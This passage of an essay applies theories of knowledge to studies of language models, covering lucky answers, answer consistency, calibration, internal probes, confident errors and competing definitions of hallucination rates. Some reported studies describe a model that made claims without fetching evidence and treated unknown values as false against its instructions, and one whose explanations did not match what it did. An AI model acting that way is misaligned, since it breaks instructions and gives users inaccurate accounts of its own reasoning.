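When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups accepted that models could have knowledge in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists).

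These figures are rough because the researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, and the percentages represent only about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists. Only about one more computer scientist answered yes than no. In the survey, "now" meant 2024, and respondents might answer differently about models that prove famous conjectures. But someone who denies that models have beliefs could consistently say the same of more capable models.

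The disapproval of the sui generis definition doesn't show that philosophers reject Williamson's view, since the survey didn't describe it accurately.

### One prompt, two worlds

A more direct way to detect lucky answers is to build questions whose answers the model can't work out from what it has seen. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave models tables of five candidates. In one type of task, a candidate qualified only if every required field was "yes", and the model had to decide whether exactly one candidate qualified. A rival candidate was missing the value for one field. Bronder told the models that a missing value was unknown, not false, and that they could look it up with one tool call.

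Each prompt fitted two sets of facts, or hidden worlds. In one world, the missing value ruled out the rival, so the correct answer was to name the remaining candidate. In the other, the rival also qualified, so the correct answer was "not established". Because the prompt was the same in both, a model that named a candidate without looking up the missing value was right in one world and wrong in the other.

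Bronder ran 64 such cases on Qwen3-32B, an open model. In 41 the model looked up the evidence, and in two it said the matter was not established. In the other 21 it named a candidate without support. Ten of these answers were wrong and 11 were right by accident. The model would have scored 54 out of 64, or 84%, on an ordinary benchmark, but only 43 of its answers, or 67%, had support.

The 11 lucky answers resemble those of Russell's man with the letter B. In one piece of recorded reasoning from these experiments, Qwen wrote that the missing field could matter, then ruled out a candidate it couldn't confirm. That amounts to treating "unknown" as "no", which the instructions had forbidden. The lucky answers also fail Nozick's first condition, because the model would have given the same answers even if they had been false.

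When a separate program supplied the missing evidence in all 21 cases, the model corrected its 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones. In a later run of 512 responses, 33 contained unsupported claims. Bronder went back to the point where the model had made each claim and continued from there with different replies. The model withdrew all 33 claims when the reply gave evidence against them. It kept all 33 when the reply gave evidence for them, or was equally long but contained no information. So the model could use the evidence but hadn't always requested it.

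The failure rate is less certain than the method, because it was about a third in the 64-case experiment but about 6% in the later run. Bronder also gave 512 prompts to Gemma 4 31B, which looked up the missing value every time and never made an unsupported claim. But Gemma might look things up even when it doesn't need to, and the test can't rule this out because none of the prompts already contained all the evidence. The two models also received prompts in different formats, and all the tasks were artificial.

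The method is harder to apply to what a model learned in training, because gaps in the training text are harder to list than empty cells in a table. One could try it with facts that change, such as who holds a certain office. Without a web search, a model has the same evidence whether or not a successor has taken over since its training data ended.

But Bronder's rule would be too strict here. It counts an answer as unsupported if any permitted value of the missing field would make it false. If we applied the rule to everything, we would reach the infallibilist's conclusion that nobody can know who holds an office without checking at that moment. The rule suits the tables because the instructions prohibited assumptions and checking took one call. For an officeholder, a researcher would have to decide which possibilities are close enough to matter, and the safety condition doesn't specify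 that either.

### Right every time

Safety requires that an answer could not easily have been false, so one natural test is to ask again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, does this with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

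*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. But when a model had to be right on every variant in every repeated attempt, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the most lenient score and the strictest ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

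These error rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five slightly older models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the most common mistakes were misjudging position or direction in a picture and miscounting objects. A model that makes these mistakes may still answer factual questions consistently, such as those about capital cities.

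The strict score also suggests that the errors cluster. If a model was right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get through four variants twice each without a mistake only

0.97^8 ≈ 78%

of the time. The best models did better than that, so they probably had trouble with a few families and were dependable on the rest. A correct answer about the mugs may then be lucky in one family and safe in another, although the model's overall accuracy is the same in both cases.

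Repeating a question measures only part of safety. Four attempts have an 80% chance of catching an error that occurs one time in three, but only a 0.4% chance of catching one that occurs one time in a thousand. Varying the question helps more, especially when the right answer changes. If a second picture has a different number of steaming mugs, a model that always answers "four" will get at least one wrong, while rewording the question about the same picture would not expose this habit.

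### Consistently wrong

A model can easily be consistent but wrong. If it takes Houston to be the capital of Texas, it may give that answer every time, however the question is worded. Humanity's First Exam would mark the answer wrong because its writers have the right answers. A user who asks the same question 20 times can check only whether the model's answers agree.

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) measured accuracy and consistency separately. Thirty-eight models each answered 60 graduate-level economics problems five times, with and without a short passage that looked relevant but wasn't. When the models had to explain their answers, the passage reduced the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1%. Consistency hardly changed, going from 0.878 to 0.869 on a scale where 1 means the same answer all five times.

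Akimitsu ran the models at a temperature of zero, which makes repeated answers alike whether they are right or wrong, so some of the consistency in their answers came from that setting. But adding an irrelevant passage was a good test of safety. A few dozen extra words are a small change, and if they turn a true answer into a false one, the true answer was fragile. Repeating the original problem would not have revealed this.

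Reynolds expects repeated sampling to help mainly where a model's answers are inconsistent. Sampling can't supply a fact the model never learned. Even a true answer that is the same in every sample may not be knowledge, as with the guess that a stranger wasn't born on 29 February. To show that this is a guess, a researcher would have to ask about someone who *was* born on that day and get the same answer.

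### Right answers with wrong explanations

One could also ask a model for its reasons and check them. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three small models. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. The average share was highest, at 68%, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. It was 55% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

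The figures depend on how strict the marking is. The study counted reasoning as flawed if its quality score was below 0.8, and the model with the highest rate of flawed reasoning may simply have written more steps, which gave it more chances to make mistakes. A student can still know the answer despite a slip in an unnecessary remark, but not if they reached it through two errors that cancelled out.

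A missing explanation can also make a correct answer look lucky. In Akimitsu's economics test without the irrelevant passage, 62.2% of final answers were correct, but only 57.9% of explanations were. About 7% of the replies contained no explanation, even though the prompt had asked for one, and Akimitsu marked their reasoning as wrong, so those replies could account for the whole gap.

Larger models can also act correctly but explain their actions wrongly. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had Claude Opus 4.5 try to speed up computer programs, using GPT-5.2 as a check. At each step, the model looked at performance measurements, stated what was slowing the program down, chose a change and saw the result. In a second task, it adjusted the training of a small neural network, where the measurements showed the problem much more directly.

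| Task | Action improved the result | Explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

On one program, the model proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which happen when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%, so the model's choice was good but its reason was apparently wrong. In the other task, the model correctly recognized that a new training method had made the network unstable, but its fix increased the network's error on test images by about 50%.

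The exact percentages are unreliable. Chacón Sartori counted an explanation as correct if the measurement changed as the model had predicted. This can happen by coincidence, which he estimates makes the results uncertain by 10 to 15 percentage points. In a side test that varied how many earlier steps the model could see, the average success rate in speeding up programs never exceeded 33.3%, far below the 72% in the table. The cases still show that a model can succeed at a task and give a fluent explanation that doesn't account for its success.

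Chacón Sartori concludes that models lack what epistemologists call a *basing relation*. To know something, a person must have good grounds for it and believe it because of those grounds. A student who hears the teacher's explanation but ignores it and guesses correctly has heard good reasons for the answer but didn't base it on them.

But an answer can have a good basis even when the explanation given for it is wrong. People often give mistaken accounts of their own choices, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977. Someone may know from the voice that John Gielgud is reading, yet be wrong about which feature of it they recognised. Claude may likewise have chosen its changes from sound experience of similar programs in its training text, then explained them wrongly. If so, it could know that a change would help without knowing why.

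A wrong explanation counts against knowledge when the answer depends on it. Researchers can sometimes test this by altering a step in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes, as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with that of California. In the program-speeding task, researchers could replace the model's theory about cache misses with a different one before it chose what to do. If it still made the same change to the program, its choice probably didn't depend on the theory, and the theory's error would be little evidence about whether the model knew what to do.

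## Whether models can tell their correct answers from their confident errors

Researchers can sometimes find out what an answer depends on by changing the facts or the reasoning behind it, but they need a new experiment for every answer. Telling knowledge from error would be much easier if the answers a model knows had some internal mark that its errors lacked. In the example of the hundred answers, intrinsic and stated confidence are both 95% for every answer, so neither can be that mark. Something else inside the network might still differ between the 95 true answers and the five false ones, or the difference might lie entirely outside the model.

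### Two calibrated models

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 95 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. Model B gives 90 answers a confidence of 1.0, and all 90 are right. It gives the other ten a confidence of 0.5, and five of those are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only B's confidence helps anyone find the errors.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. Model A scores 0.5, because all its answers are tied. For model B there are 95 × 5 = 475 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence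 in 450 of them, and the other 25 are ties, so

AUROC = (450 + 25/2) / 475 ≈ 0.97.

The film club from the poster example would have to spend £400 checking all 100 of model A's answers, at £4 each. With model B, it could print 90 names unchecked and spend £40 checking the other ten.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If model B gave 0.7 instead of 1.0 and 0.6 instead of 0.5, its AUROC would stay the same, but the model would no longer be calibrated. A model can therefore have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse, like model A.

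### Early methods

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested two ways of having a model assess itself. In one, the model proposed an answer and then gave the probability that it was true, which they called P(True). In the other, they trained a model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without considering any particular answer. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. P(True) worked better when the prompt also included several of the model's own sampled answers. P(IK) rose, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant source or a hint, but it was poorly calibrated on new kinds of tasks.

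Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect hallucinations, doesn't require the model to assess itself. Researchers sample several answers, group them by meaning and calculate

H = −Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the probability of the i-th meaning. If every sample says Fincher, the entropy is 0. For the 40 Finchers, 25 Tarantinos and 35 Coppolas of an earlier example, it is about 1.08, using natural logarithms. High entropy suggests that the model is making up its answer. But a model that names Houston as the capital of Texas in every sample also has an entropy of 0. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes the method as detecting only a subset of hallucinations, the "confabulations".

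### The cost of removing errors

Most of the AUROC figures that Yona and colleagues collected for methods of this kind fell between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

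To see what such figures mean in practice, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for correct and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. The AUROC was 0.71. When they withheld the least confident answers until wrong answers made up 5% of the total, they also withheld 52% of the correct ones.

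The 5% is a share of all the questions, including those the simulated model no longer answered. For every 100 questions, the model started with 75 correct answers and 25 wrong ones. It ended with 36 correct and 5 wrong, so about one in eight of its remaining answers was still wrong.

With an AUROC of 0.85, reaching the same target means withholding about 28% of the correct answers, and the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The exact losses depend on the shape of the distributions, which Yona and colleagues chose to resemble published results. A model that is usually right would face the same trade-off. If its scores overlapped as they do in the simulation, cutting its errors from five in a hundred to one in a hundred would mean withholding about 49 of its 95 correct answers.

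Yona and colleagues suspect that models may lack the information needed to separate truths from errors perfectly. They acknowledge the objection that models do have this information and researchers need better probes to find it.

### Confident errors

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that don't come from uncertainty, which even a good measure of uncertainty would miss. They started with questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then added an introduction that should not have changed the answer. In one version, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a test, and Bob has to answer.

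Some of the answers were now wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured the model's certainty by the first token's probability, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors, but between 10% and 40% of the errors were still above the threshold. About 20% of the base Mistral 7B model's errors in the child version had a probability of at least 0.5, and about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was at least as confident in its errors as Gemma 2 9B.

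On one set of trivia questions, the confident errors that Llama made in the two versions overlapped by 27%, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen errors, so they were not just random noise. The Alice and Bob version is a slightly unfair test, because the introduction says Alice is the smarter student and Bob only needs to pass. A model might give a wrong answer because it expects Bob to get the question wrong. The child version doesn't have this problem.

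A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), separated errors on questions that a model could otherwise answer from errors on questions it consistently got wrong. Shifting the model's activations in a direction that favours true answers corrected up to 22% of errors of the first kind and less than 8% of the second, which suggests that the distinction is real. Some methods for reducing errors worked well on average but failed disproportionately on confident errors of the first kind.

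Trying more wordings of a question can reveal that a model is able to answer it correctly, but no number of failures proves that it can't, since another wording might work. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes this limit explicit in its definitions.

### Signals inside the network

The best case for an internal mark of truth comes from probes. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that it matters a great deal where a probe looks. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", most earlier probes would have used the last token. Orgad and colleagues used the activations at "Hartford". On trivia questions, the AUROCs for telling correct replies from wrong ones were:

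| Method | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability within the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 |

So the activations contain information about correctness that the output probabilities don't fully reflect. But when Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on another, it rarely predicted correctness better than those probabilities did. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Any internal signal of truth therefore seems to differ between kinds of question.

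Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to detect different patterns of error. The probes were good at detecting questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers (AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90). They were much worse at detecting questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67), an error that repeated sampling also misses.

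*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) went further and argued that models have "hidden knowledge", which they encode but don't express. For each question, the researchers paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and measured the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. The scores came from either the model's output probabilities or a probe. Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

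In one example, Gemma was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is harder than it looks because BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of giving it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | almost 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | almost 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
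| Stellantis | No | almost 0 | 0.002 |

The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, even though Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model had never given it.

Ranking the answers to one question is easier than telling which answers to different questions are right. "Volvo", a correct answer, came second in the probe's ranking, but its score was only 0.080, so anyone who read the score as a confidence would have rejected it. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to select from 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Even when they made sure the right answer was among the candidates, the probe selected it 32% of the time.

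It is also doubtful that information a probe can extract counts as knowledge. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied questions that small models answered wrongly even though probes could read the first token of the correct answer in the middle layers. They raised the final layer's support for that token to the level typical of the model's successes. In most of the models, this made the correct token the top prediction in the majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Ruscio and Thompson describe their probes as measuring what can be decoded and expressly avoid calling it belief or knowledge.

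### Recall and truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something. For example, a model may have learned to associate Barack Obama strongly with Chicago, which gives the right answer when the question is where he taught law but the wrong one when it is where he was born. Both answers draw on what the model has learned about Obama, whereas a model that names a birthplace for someone it has no information about isn't recalling anything.

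To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer. If this changed the output more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. Of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. Methods for detecting errors reached AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on the unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the associated ones. When they trained the model to refuse questions it got wrong but still answer the ones it got right, it learned to refuse 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors and 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

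Cheang and colleagues selected the associated errors for their dependence on the name, so these errors were bound to resemble correct answers to some extent. But disrupting other parts of the computation, which played no part in the selection, also had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors.

This explains how a probe can have a good AUROC and still miss the most convincing errors. AUROC averages over the wrong answers, so a probe that scores 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones will score about 0.85 on all of Llama's errors. Users may also see associated errors more often than the overall share of such errors suggests. Nearly three in ten errors about the best-known subjects were associated, compared with almost none for the least-known.

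So there is probably an internal mark, but it separates recall from guessing better than it separates truth from error. A probe has a good chance of finding the five false answers in our example if they are guessed birthdays, but it may well miss them if they are answers like "Houston".

### Feeling of knowing

People often feel that they could answer a question before the answer comes to mind. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, looked for something similar by asking seven models whether they could answer a question correctly and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They then taught the models new facts and asked again. Finally, they trained the updated models to judge more accurately what they could answer. The AUROCs were:

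| Model | Originally | After learning facts | After training the judgement too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

In tests by Fu and colleagues, all seven models answered more questions correctly after learning new facts, but six became worse at telling which questions they could answer. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 39% to 51% correct, while its AUROC, a measure of this ability, dropped almost to the level of guessing. Fu and colleagues traced the judgement to layers about two thirds of the way through the network. Earlier research had located factual recall about one third of the way through, so the two abilities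 may depend on partly separate mechanisms.

Fu and colleagues found that a Qwen model became more decided about whether it could solve a mathematics problem when it reasoned about the problem first. This doesn't show that its judgement improved, because they measured how well the model's leaning partway through predicted its own final "yes" or "no", not whether that answer was correct. The model could have been growing more certain of the wrong answer.

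A person's feeling of knowing draws on something that other people can't observe. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have a similar advantage in predicting their own success. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either the model's own activations or those of a different model reading the same question. They mainly tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On complete sets of factual and mathematical questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage over another model's.

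That might be because the models succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those questions, a model's own activations did help with facts, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. They didn't help with mathematics.

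The advantage is real but tiny. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen 3 32B, the reported gains on trivia questions imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.49 to 0.57, close to guessing. Question difficulty seems to be the main predictor of success, and another model can judge it just as well. However, these probes used only the question, and Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signals in the answer. A model may therefore have more private information about an answer after producing it.

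*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions that they should have been unable or unlikely to answer, such as questions about invented people or events after their training. Models that declined or hedged more often were not reliably better calibrated when they answered without hedging, though 14 models are too few to settle the point. A model that declined every question would have scored perfectly for restraint, so this score can't show whether a model distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't.

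### Whether knowers must be able to tell

Externalists hold that a true belief can be knowledge because of something the believer cannot detect, such as the reliability of the process that produced it. On their view, someone can know something without being able to tell their knowledge from error. Prichard and Cook Wilson thought that a person could always tell the difference by reflecting.

By Prichard's standard, model A knows none of its answers, for the same reason as our original model. Model B doesn't know the five true answers to which it gave 0.5. Its other 90 true answers might be knowledge, but getting all 90 right doesn't guarantee that. If B ever gave a false answer with a confidence of 1.0, and nothing else distinguished that answer from the 90, Prichard would have to conclude that B had known none of the 90.

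Externalists can say that model A knows many of its 95 answers, depending on how it reached each one. They have reason to treat model B's two groups of answers differently, because one comes from a process that is always right and the other from a process that is right half the time. Reliabilists need a principled way to decide which answers to count together, so discrimination is useful to them. Orgad and colleagues found good AUROCs, which give some support for dividing a real model's answers this way.

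On Prichard's view, the confident errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* count against models having knowledge, because a model that can be nearly certain and wrong can't tell that it knows from being nearly certain. An externalist can reply that the model may still know the answer when someone asks plainly, even if it goes wrong when a child asks. But this reply is doubtful if knowledge has to be safe, because if an irrelevant introduction is enough to make the model answer falsely, its true answer could easily have been false. Simhi and colleagues describe the model as knowing the answer because it answered correctly several times, which is a weaker standard than either view requires.

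A model that answers "Chicago" to any question about Obama and a city will be right about where he taught law, but only because that question happens to fit the association. Externalists should call that luck rather than knowledge. Prichard would add that the model can't tell this lucky answer from its mistaken answer that Obama was born in Chicago.

Hidden knowledge hardly meets Prichard's standard, because researchers need an answer key to train the probe that finds it. A brain scan that revealed a forgotten name wouldn't enable the patient to recall it. Externalists don't require the model to be able to find the answer by reflection, but most of them do require belief. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a representation counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Gemma's representation of "Volvo Buses" seems to have barely influenced the model's output, so it is a doubtful case of belief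 at best.

The findings on feeling of knowing favour the externalists. The small Qwen model is most naturally described as having learned new facts but become worse at telling which facts it had learned. Prichard can't accept this, since he thinks that knowing always brings the ability to tell that one knows. Training the model's judgement then raised its AUROC from 0.519 to 0.790 without increasing the number of questions it answered correctly. It seems more accurate to say that the model learned something about itself than that it came closer to knowing the answers, as Prichard's view implies. Prichard could reply that a model with an AUROC of 0.790 is still far from being able to tell whether it knows, so it knew nothing at any stage.

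That reply would also exclude much human knowledge. Most people have at some time been completely sure of a friend's birthday and been wrong. If such a memory feels just like the accurate ones, Prichard has to say that they don't know any of their friends' birthdays. More plausibly, they know the birthdays they remember properly and are mistaken about the other one. A model can likewise know some answers and be mistaken about others, if it has beliefs at all.

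## What counts as a hallucination, and how the count changes

People who disagree about whether a model's confident answers are knowledge also tend to disagree about which of its answers are hallucinations. Depending on the definition they choose, the same set of answers can have a hallucination rate of 15% or 67%.

### What each view would count

Someone who thinks models have no beliefs can judge only their outputs, so the natural definition of a hallucination is any false answer, however the model words it. Yona and colleagues describe this as the traditional view. It is easy to apply because a grader needs only a list of correct answers. By this definition, "David Lynch directed *Fight Club*" and "It may have been David Lynch, but I'm not sure" are equally hallucinations.

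Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations, meaning false answers that a model gives without appropriate qualification. They call an error with a suitable hedge "a hypothesis offered for consideration". They argue that we don't expect doctors to know everything, and that we trust them because they distinguish a diagnosis from a guess. In 1912, Russell also didn't class hesitant beliefs as errors.

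Those who think degrees of confidence are enough look at how confidence relates to truth across many answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat hallucination as a common form of "semantic miscalibration", in which a model's expressed confidence doesn't match the correctness of its claims. This account fits an overconfident model better than it fits our perfectly calibrated model with the hundred answers. If hallucination were only miscalibration, the calibrated model would never hallucinate. But Hu and colleagues also describe hallucinating as generating false or unsupported content as if it were true, and the model's five false answers fit that description.

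Anyone who thinks people should express doubt unless they know the answer has a reason to count some true answers as hallucinations too. A model that makes up a stranger's birthday and happens to get the date right has done the same thing as when it makes up a wrong date. On this view, any answer given without an expression of doubt is a hallucination if it is not knowledge.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2026) that researchers on automatic summaries have long counted as a hallucination any passage that the original document doesn't support, even if it is true. By that standard, a summary of an article about a company contains a hallucination if the model adds the founder's correct name from memory.

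Lucky truths are hard to count mainly because finding them takes special tests, such as Bronder's prompts that fit two different sets of facts. The count also depends on the theory of knowledge behind it. An infallibilist would have to count nearly every unhedged answer a model gives as a hallucination, so the definition is useful only with a less demanding theory.

### A thousand questions

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It answers 700 correctly, including 40 that it states without hedging but gets right by luck. We can assume it knows the other 660. It answers 200 incorrectly, 150 without hedging and 50 with a hedge, and declines to answer the remaining 100.

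| What counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| False answers, as a share of all questions | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| False answers, as a share of attempts | 200 / 900 | 22% |
| Confident errors, as a share of all questions | 150 / 1,000 | 15% |
| Flat answers that are not knowledge, as a share of all questions | (150 + 40) / 1,000 | 19% |
| False answers, as a share of all responses that were not correct | 200 / 300 | 67% |

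Three of the rates count the same 200 false answers but divide by different totals. The 20% is the chance that a question gets a false answer. The 22% is the chance that an answer from the model is false, which is more useful to someone who already has one. Yona and colleagues recommend tracking both accuracy (70% here) and accuracy on attempted questions (78%). A common summary called F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, about 74%.

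The 19% and the 20% are nearly equal, but they cover different answers. Both include the 150 confident errors, but the 19% also includes the 40 lucky truths, while the 20% includes the 50 hedged errors.

Changing the definition can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model also answers 700 questions correctly, gives 170 wrong answers, all without hedging, and declines to answer 130. It has a lower rate of false answers than the first model (17% against 20%) but a higher rate of confident errors (17% against 15%), so each developer could truthfully advertise the lower hallucination rate by choosing the definition that favors its model.

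### Mismatch with a specified source

To use any of these rates, we have to assume that everyone agrees which answers are false. Liu and colleagues point out that this depends on what the answers are checked against. Suppose a model reads a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who tests factual knowledge might not, because it is true.

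Their proposal, which they first published in December 2025, is that a hallucination is a mismatch with a specified *reference world model*. This is whatever settles the facts for the task, such as a document, a database, or a chess position together with the rules of chess. Besides this reference W, a tester has to specify which part of it the model can see, and a policy P for deciding which source prevails when two of them conflict. A truth function T then labels each claim as true, false or unknown. If a model produces the output y in response to an input x, and C(y) is the set of claims in that output, then

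y contains a hallucination ⇔ T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y).

In one of their examples, a model is given a document that describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, with no real capital. The model writes that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live in Freedonia. The claim about the capital is false, so the output contains a hallucination. The truth of the population claim is unknown, because the document doesn't settle it. Under the older definition for summaries, the population claim would also count as a hallucination, since the document doesn't support it.

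Liu and colleagues object to the view, which they attribute to Kalai and colleagues, that hallucination is mainly a problem of calibration. They imagine an agent that has to submit a web form but whose internal picture of the page leaves out the "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent may reply that it isn't sure how to finish, which avoids a false claim but leaves the form unsubmitted. Better calibration can stop a model from stating its mistakes and still leave those mistakes uncorrected.

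That is a good reason to want more from a model than calibration, but it doesn't show that the calibration view is wrong about hallucination. By their own definition, the unsure agent doesn't hallucinate, so calibration has removed the hallucination and left only ignorance. Our hundred answers would have made a better counterexample.

Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for cases where a model's picture of the world is wrong, excluding those where it may register its own uncertainty but has learned in training to sound confident anyway. Their formula doesn't make this distinction. A chatbot that writes that "PGGB" stands for "Perfect Guard Group Buy" has made a false claim, whether it had a mistaken picture or was only guessing. To exclude the guesses, a tester would have to examine the model's internal workings. The proposal would then lose one of its main attractions, that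 a program can label every claim in chess or a simulated database.

With real-world facts as the reference, the formula clearly covers the 150 confident errors in the thousand-question example and leaves out the 40 lucky truths. The 50 hedged errors are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues hold that "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true", and that a hedged claim falls outside their definition unless it is falsifiable, such as "X is 70% likely to be true". But looking up the answer usually can't show that a single probability statement was false. That requires testing calibration across many of them.

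### The AA-Omniscience rate

The 67% in the table may look like a trick, but Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates its widely reported "hallucination rate" in this way. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the benchmark with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no tools, and their instructions were to answer only if confident. A grading model sorted the responses into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place:

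| Group | Example response |
|---|---|
| Correct (c) | "24.8" |
| Partially correct (p) | "25" |
| Incorrect (i) | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" |
| Not attempted (a) | A statement that the model isn't certain without checking a source |

The hallucination rate is

i / (p + i + a),

the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct. "Not attempted" is only for responses that give no answer, so a grader who followed these rules would presumably mark our model's 50 hedged errors as incorrect. With no partially correct answers, the rate is 200 / (0 + 200 + 100), or 67%.

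The AA-Omniscience rate is meant to measure what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. One advantage is that a tester can't lower it by adding questions that every model gets right. If we remove 400 questions that our model answers correctly, its false answers rise from 20% to 33% of all questions, but the AA-Omniscience rate stays at 67%.

However, a model can improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. Suppose our model learns the answers to the 100 questions it used to decline. It now gives 800 correct answers and the same 200 wrong ones, so its rate rises from 67% to 100%. A model that answered 999 questions correctly and one wrongly would also have a rate of 100%.

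The rate also counts every correct answer as knowledge. If the 40 lucky answers were guesses, our model didn't know the answers to 340 questions and answered 240 of them, or 71%.

Readers who want the share of all questions that a model gets wrong can work it out from the two published figures:

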